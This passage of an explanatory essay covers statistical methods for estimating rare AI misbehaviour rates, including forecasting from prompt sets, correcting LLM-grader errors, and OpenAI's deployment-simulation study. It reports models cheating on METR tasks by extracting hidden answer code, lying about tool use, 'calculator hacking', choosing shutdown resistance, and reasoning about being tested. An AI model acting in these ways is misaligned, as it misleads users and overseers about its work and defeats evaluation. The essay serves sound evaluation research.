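Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with outcomes on much larger sets. The baseline was a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table shows the average errors as factors, converted from the logarithmic scale used in the paper.

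| Quantity | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | factor of about 50 | factor of about 240 |
| Behaviour frequency | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk | factor of about 20 | factor of about 330 |

An error of a factor of 50 around the example's 2.1% forecast would allow a true value anywhere from 0.04% to 100%. However, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average error.

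Underestimating a risk gives a developer false confidence, so the direction of the errors matters. The forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk. In a related experiment, the overestimates grew as the forecasts reached further ahead.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues saved computing time by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a key word within it, as a stand-in for all the harmful answers a model could give. In a smaller test, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the key word. The typical error in worst-query risk was only a factor of about 1.5 in this test, though the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above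 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as resisting a shutdown, across 100,000 sets of instructions for different assistant roles. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it acts freely.

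Jones and colleagues believe that the method would extend to billions of prompts, since the fitted line would need to go only a little further. This is optimistic, because their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. Ten points determine the line, so a chance difference in one or two of them can change a distant forecast considerably.

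Angell and colleagues offer a partial remedy, since importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probabilities of real harmful answers with less computation. They also made their own forecast without fitting a line. If a share F of test prompts has an elicitation probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99% and 100 new prompts, this is 63%. The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was easy because they split their 7,725 paraphrases at random, so almost every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request that was also in the test set.

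### Which estimator is best depends on the cost of errors

Methods for estimating rare events also need to be tested, and the choice of scoring rule can change which method ranks first. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared four methods on very small models with one to four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The reference values came from an earlier study that ran about 4.3 billion random inputs.

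Two of the methods search for inputs that trigger the token, but for the rarest tokens they often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A third method works on the model's internal state and usually gave estimates that were too high.

Parulekar and Liu's own method also uses the internal state, but breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, if a tenth of the cases that reach each of six successive thresholds pass it, one case in a million passes all six. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were serious underestimates.

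A common scoring rule, the Itakura–Saito loss, gives a penalty of about 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so some methods cannot be compared. Parulekar and Liu propose a rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user adjust how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. When the two were penalised about equally, their method came first on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the method that usually overestimates scored best.

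A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer estimates that are too high, while a team with limited time to investigate alarms might not. Parulekar and Liu warn that even their reference values are uncertain. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the standard error is roughly half the value. They also say their method can't certify a model as safe, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models or on whole answers.

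### If real prompts differ from the test prompts

The rule of three and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues both assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. The shop's assistant from earlier, for example, never makes false claims about searches when customers ask about their orders, but does so in 30% of answers to requests for current prices. An evaluator who tests it on 1,000 questions about orders will find no false claims and report an upper bound of 0.3%, although the true rate across the shop's customers is 2%.

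Forecasting doesn't solve the problem, because a line fitted to the most dangerous questions about orders can't predict what will happen with price requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only changes in the number of prompts, not their kind. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real prompts arrive. Some developers replay past conversations for a similar reason. But users find new uses for a model after release, and attackers change their requests when it refuses.

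A larger test makes the result more misleading if it uses the wrong prompts. If the evaluator asked a million questions about orders and found no false claims, the upper bound on the rate would fall to 0.0003%, but 2% of the answers to the shop's customers would still contain a false claim.

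## What if the grader that labels the outputs makes mistakes?

Evaluators need to know whether each output belongs to the behaviour class. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 outputs per model, and few evaluators can pay people to read that many for every behaviour they test. Instead, evaluators usually give the written definition to another language model, which labels the outputs. Pinterest, an image-sharing company, uses such a grader to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grader made labelling about 15 times faster than human review and cut the cost by more than 90%.

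A larger sample reduces random error but not a grader's systematic error. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, it will still wrongly flag about 2% of them in a larger sample.

### From flags to a rate

The *sensitivity* of a grader is the share of hits that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other outputs that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs show the behaviour, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. On average, 10,000 outputs divide like this:

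| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the behaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not show it | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All outputs | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 2.88% of the outputs, almost three times the true rate, and 198 of its 288 flags (69%) are false. It wrongly flags only a small share of the harmless outputs, but these add up because there are 99 harmless outputs for every hit. Even with 100,000 outputs, the usual 95% interval would run from about 2.8% to 3.0%, well above the true rate of 1%.

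An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards. Let R be the true rate, F the flagged share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from hits that the grader catches and from other outputs that it flags by mistake:

F = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

Collecting the terms in R gives F = (Se + Sp − 1) × R + (1 − Sp), so:

R = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example this is 0.0088/0.88, or 1%. Statisticians call the formula the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests.

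The same grader would understate the rate of a common behaviour. If the true rate were 50%, it would flag only 46% of outputs. Its false alarms and misses cancel out at a true rate of about 17%. The flagged share is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above.

For rare behaviours, false alarms matter much more than misses. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts produces about as many false flags as true ones. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader mainly to avoid false alarms. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false alarm rate exceeds a tenth of the measured rate. In the example above, the false alarm rate is about 70% of the measured rate.

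### Uncertainty about the grader

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by asking people to label some of the same outputs. Small errors in these estimates have large effects on the corrected rate. If the evaluator in the example put specificity at 97.5% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would be 0.4%, and at 98.5% it would be 1.6%. The confidence interval therefore has to account for uncertainty about the grader as well as about the sample of outputs.

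Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that does this:

SE² = [ F(1 − F)/n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the grader labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hits and non-hits among the outputs that people labelled. Suppose the grader labels 10,000 outputs, and people label another 1,000 chosen at random and find ten hits. The standard error is 0.55 percentage points. Unlimited grader labels would reduce it only to 0.51 points, because they shrink only the first term.

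Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 tests at each of 21 true rates, using a grader whose two error rates were 10% and 30%. Intervals calculated from the raw labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

The uncertainty also affects decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit. It converts the limit into the share of outputs the grader would flag at that rate, then lowers that share to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the grader. With the grader above, a true failure rate of 2% corresponds to a flagged share of 3.76%. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, a model would pass if the grader flagged less than about 3.4% of 10,000 outputs.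 With error rates estimated from the 1,000 human labels, the threshold drops to 2.9%, and the example model, at 2.88%, would only just pass.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the rate without estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator compares human and grader labels on a random subset, then subtracts the average difference (grader minus human) from the grader's rate on the other outputs. Suppose people find 10 hits in a random subset of 1,000 outputs, and the grader flags 29 outputs in the same subset. The grader's rate is 1.9 percentage points too high on this subset. If it flags 2.88% of the other 10,000 outputs, the corrected estimate is 0.98%.

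A refined version, called PPI++, starts from the human result and uses the grader only as far as it helps:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged share of the other outputs − flagged share of the subset)

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary method, and at λ = 0 it doesn't use the grader's labels. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest standard error. In the example, that λ is about 0.28.

| Method, with 1,000 human and 10,000 grader labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
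|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.55 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 0.48 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the grader, because most of the grader's flags are false. PPI++ adds about as much precision as 330 extra human labels would. The same grader is more useful for common behaviours. At a true rate of 50%, even the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower the standard error from 1.6 percentage points to 1.0.

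Tests on real data also favour PPI++ over the other corrections. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They corrected the results with human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each set, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The uncorrected 90% intervals almost always contained the true share for some combinations of grader and chatbot pair, and never did for others. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

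But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of only about 23 to 26 points, so the graders seem to have added nothing. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. On this kind of data, none of the seven graders they tried made the correction more precise than human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models, and GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test. People's preferences between chatbot answers are hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with them only 68% of the time. A grader may do much better on a question with a clear answer, such as whether a model's claim to have run a search is true.

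### Which outputs should people label?

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wide intervals, because it still works when the human-labelled set contains a different share of hits than the test outputs. Suppose an evaluator builds a human-labelled set in which half the outputs are hits. The grader would flag 46% of this set, 4 points too low. Ordinary prediction-powered inference would therefore add 4 points to the 2.88% and report 6.9%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 1%.

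This advantage depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that both measures can differ greatly even between two models answering the same questions. On biology questions from the test MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma's answers and 1.38 for Qwen's, where 1 is no better than guessing.

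| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the result worse than no correction. Only PPI++ identified the better model with any confidence, but its interval did not include the true difference of 4.8 points. The safest approach is therefore to label a random sample of outputs from each model in the test, though no correction can help much when the grader is this inaccurate.

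High overall agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes a panel of six models that scored 860 essays on four topics. The panel's agreement with trained raters was "substantial" by the usual convention. Its raw scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays showed none (p = 0.47). The panel had been slightly generous to one topic and slightly harsh on another. After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the false difference disappeared. The same kind of error can distort comparisons of models, for instance if a grader favours long answers and one model writes longer ones.

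### When people disagree about the definition

All these corrections assume that the human label is right. If one reader counts "Prices currently start at £40" as a false claim to have run a search and another doesn't, there is no agreed label to correct towards. Such cases can be common among supposed grader errors. At Pinterest, for example, experts who review wrongly flagged posts typically find that they come close to breaking the rules.

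A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a definition can matter. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

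| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR may have missed some cheating, and better detection would reduce this grader error. But even with perfect detection, METR would still have to choose between these rules. Each interval shows only how much the estimate might vary by chance under one rule, so the interval around 11.3 hours ends at 40 hours, far below 270. More tasks and more runs would narrow the intervals, but they would still centre on different values.

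Averaging the figures wouldn't help either, because they measure different things. The 11.3 hours describes what the model achieves within the rules. This may understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The figure of over 270 hours includes tasks the model passed without doing the intended work. It is also far beyond what the test can measure, because the tasks take people a day at most, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

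METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Evaluators can likewise report a behaviour rate under each reasonable definition, along with the number of outputs whose label depends on the definition.

### Checking the grader by hand

Human labels are most useful when at least two people label each output without seeing each other's labels, the grader's label or the name of the model. Where they disagree, they can look for the unclear part of the definition, rewrite it and label a new set of outputs. Pinterest compares its grader with the majority vote of three human labels before using a new measurement.

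The simplest agreement statistic is the share of outputs that get the same label from both, but it is misleading for rare behaviours. The grader in the example agrees with the truth on 97.9% of outputs, while a grader that never flags anything would agree on 99%. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

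Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is 0.46 for the example grader and 0 for the one that never flags anything. Kappa can help in deciding whether a grader is worth using, but as the essay example shows, the correction can still be necessary when kappa is high.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition. It also warns against adjusting the grader's instructions using the same outputs that will be used to measure its errors, because this would make the grader look more accurate than it is. Thirty labels are far too few for rare behaviour, because at a true rate of 1%, a random set of 30 outputs has only a 26% chance of containing at least one example of the behaviour.

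Sampling the flagged and unflagged outputs separately is more efficient. In the example, people could read all 288 flagged outputs and a random 712 of the 9,712 unflagged ones. They would find 90 hits among the flagged outputs and probably one or none in the unflagged sample. The evaluator would scale up any hits in that sample to all the unflagged outputs and add the 90 confirmed hits. This takes the same 1,000 human labels as labelling outputs at random, but the standard error is about 0.15 points, half as large. If the 712 contained no hits, missed hits could still raise the rate by up to about 0.4 points, by the rule of three.

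*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a grader to flag posts in which AI agents revealed information about their owners. People who checked the grader's labels confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts (77%) and found six missed cases among 361 unflagged posts (1.7%). The study calls the 1.7% a false negative rate and concludes that misses are rare. But a false negative rate is the share of real cases that the grader missed, and 1.7% is the share of unflagged posts that were real cases. At these error rates, a grader that flagged 5% of all posts, for example, would have missed about 29% of the real cases.

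Reading outputs also reveals why a grader fails, which error rates can't show. Reading a few transcripts would have exposed the scoring program described earlier, which read only the first character of each answer. When a measured rate suddenly rises at Pinterest, staff rerun the grader on the same posts and send experts the flagged posts that most influenced the result before accepting the rise as real.

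## Does a rate measured before release hold in real use?

Even with a perfect grader, the rate among real users may differ from the rate in a test because evaluators choose hard prompts, models can often recognise a test, and people use a model differently after its release.

OpenAI tests new models on real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its report on that model's release tests, OpenAI warns that these prompts are deliberately difficult and that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. It repeats the warning for GPT-5.6. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares such tests with real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 21% of its answers to the hard prompts, but in about 0.06% of its replies to users.

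The rate on test prompts can rise while the rate in real use falls, so dividing every test result by a fixed number would not reliably predict the real rate. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of hard prompts on which the model gave unsafe help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Williams and colleagues found that the rate in real traffic fell over the same period, from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

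*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more samples only give a more precise estimate of its test behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

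Changes in use can alter a rate even if the model stays the same, as the example of the shop's assistant showed. New uses can also reveal new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests and safeguards.

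### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed *deployment simulation* to make tests more like real use. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
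4. Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the flagged replies. Their share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

In the notation used earlier for behaviour rates, the forecast and the real rate are:

forecast = Σ w₁(x) · q(x)

real rate = Σ w₂(x) · p(x)

Here x is a conversation opening, and w₁(x) and w₂(x) are its shares of the old and new models' traffic, respectively. The new model misbehaves after that opening with probability q(x) in the simulation and p(x) in the real product. The forecast is exact if people's conversations stay the same and the simulation works just like the product.

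The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made forecasts for 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of misleading behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool. The researchers left out business accounts, third-party software built on the models, the coding product Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The rates may not apply to what was left out.

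OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but the main ones were registered after the release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so the main forecasts were still blind to the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

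### Did misbehaviour rise or fall as forecast?

The most important question for a release decision is whether a problem is about to become much more common. In 13 cases, the real rate of some category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the hard prompts did so in seven. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports these results as 92% and 54%, without the number of cases.

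With so few cases, the percentages are very uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 67% to 99% for the simulation and from 29% to 77% for the hard prompts. A paired comparison is more informative. The simulation alone was right in five cases and the hard prompts alone in none, which gives a p-value of 0.06 in McNemar's test. Three of those five cases concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts, so the hard prompts could not predict a direction of change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the hard prompts in seven. The simulation is probably better at predicting large changes, but 13 cases from seven related categories can't show by how much.

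The figure of 12 in 13 (92%) also covers only the rates that changed a lot, and before release a developer has only forecasts of which those will be. Across all 27 cases in the published table, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in about 12. It got the direction right in ten of those, and the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times in seven. Such a forecast is still a useful warning, though less reliable than 92% suggests. In the 14 cases where the real change was smaller than 1.5 times, the simulation got the direction right in eight, about as often as a coin toss would.

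### How close were the forecast rates?

The following table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
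| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this problem would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. Chance can't explain the error, because in 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases, while the forecast rate would produce about three.

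Williams and colleagues' *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times greater. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Both figures need a comparison, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have predicted its rates about as well. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for that assumption, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

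The researchers had planned a formal test of this comparison. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count of K flagged replies in N:

score = −( K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ) / N

In 11 of 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts scored better (lower) than the assumption that nothing changes, but their average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviours dominate this average, so one category can decide the result. Without the bad forecast for false facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

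Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is weak support for the simulation, because choosing those categories guarantees that the no-change assumption is wrong by at least that much. The simulation did better in only three of the nine categories that changed less. A developer could reasonably use it to look for large changes, but should not expect it to improve the estimate for every category.

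The simulation did better in the planned comparison with the hard prompts. The researchers converted each model's score on those prompts into an expected real rate, using the three earlier models as a guide, and the simulation was closer to the real rate for six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, they had corrected an error in these conversions after seeing the real rates, and they say the result should not count as confirmation. They also corrected a copying mistake in the GPT-5.2 rate for false facts that had made the simulation look more accurate than it was.

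### Where the errors came from

The simulation can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. That gives a third quantity, Σ w₂(x) · q(x), and the total error splits into two factors:

forecast / real rate = [ Σ w₁(x)q(x) / Σ w₂(x)q(x) ] × [ Σ w₂(x)q(x) / Σ w₂(x)p(x) ]

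The first factor compares old and new openings in the same simulation. It covers changes in what users ask and in the earlier replies, which the old model wrote in one set and the new model wrote in the other. The second factor compares the simulation with the real product, using the same model and the same kind of conversations. The two factors can cancel out, so a forecast can be right by luck, for example if old openings halve the estimate and the simulation doubles it.

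Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this, but their paper has no new ChatGPT forecasts to show how much the fix helped. The GPT-5.5 system card forecast that 0.056% of replies would violate the harassment policy before other safeguards acted, but it calls the method experimental and says its biases are sometimes significant.

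Old conversations caused smaller errors in this study, but the test was an easy one, because the openings were at most a few months old and the real rates for GPT-5.4 cover only two weeks, starting a week after release. Rates also moved a good deal from week to week while a single model was in use. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available, and caution that their results do not show how well the method would work if a new model could do something quite different from the old one.

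The comparison also can't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both rates. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add about ten cases per 100,000 to both the forecast and the real rate, and the two would agree more closely. Errors can also enter before grading. In its tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had led the grader to wrongly flag replies for invented facts.

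### Finding problems nobody was tracking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had no test for it. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found the behaviour, so the method could have revealed it before release. The researchers describe this evidence as limited, and it covers only one, fairly common behaviour. OpenAI also doesn't expect the replay to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

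A replay stops after a single reply, so it misses failures that only the user's reaction reveals. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to delete some data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and the code deleted whole rows. A grader might see nothing wrong with the reply, but the user came back to report that all the data had gone. Sheahan searched real conversations for signs that users were becoming unhappy and found that those conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. This kind of search can only begin once people are using the model.

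### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming* (reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model).

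| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

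For each traditional test, including two not shown here, the model identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". The 5.38% of real conversations that it misclassified as tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model may be able to recognise a test without behaving differently in it. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every AIME problem as a test when asked, but it rarely reasoned about grading while solving one, and doing so probably wouldn't change a mathematics answer much. Recognisability is a greater concern in tests of scheming, where the model often reasoned about oversight and the researchers' monitor classified this reasoning as affecting its decisions.

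The close match between real and simulated traffic is the study's clearest result, since it rests on over 200,000 transcripts of each kind. It shows that replayed chats contain few signs of a test that GPT-5.2 can detect. A newer model might detect more, and two of the three measures would miss any awareness of being tested that the model didn't write down. This awareness was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A comment on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that the difference arises because tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test.

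OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did a lot of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they know that someone is watching. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by simply raising the misbehaviour rate measured in a test. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

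### Agents are harder to replay

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return, but a developer can't safely let an unreleased model change real files or send real messages in a test. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

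The simulation was tested on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated ending side by side and had to pick the real one. When the tool simulator had no extra information, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in the real runs.

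These results show that coding work can be replayed realistically, but they cover only one company's staff and one judge. OpenAI acknowledges in a later post that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested, and that newer models are better at spotting them. We therefore can't assume that the low awareness rates for replayed chats also hold for agents.

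### A trial with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT traffic because it is private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their chats. The researchers took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer models rewrite the final reply, and compared the results with real rates in 19 categories.

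For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. Estimates from WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use. These results are better than one might expect, since the conversations are two to three years old and two thirds of them contain at most two user messages.

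Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, as for the rest. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Hiding it raised the average error for misleading behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat therefore gives a reasonable rough estimate of how often ordinary chat failures occur, but a poor one for agents.

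Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed closely with results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, on the 11 models that both covered. The judge was an OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking, but both judges could share the same preference. The researchers also had no real traffic from the other companies, so they could not check whether WildChat predicts real rates for those companies' models.

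### OpenAI checked its own forecasts

OpenAI built the models, chose the categories, supplied the conversations, ran the graders and judged the forecasts. In its favour, the company published its failures in detail, including a planned test that did not support the method and a correction that made its results look worse. But readers have to trust the rates it reports for real use, because nobody outside the company can check them.

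No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Outside researchers could repeat the WildChat replay on models they can access, but they would need real traffic to check its rates. Another developer could repeat the whole study with its own models and conversations, which would also show whether the method works outside ChatGPT.

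## What do developers and evaluators report, and what should they?

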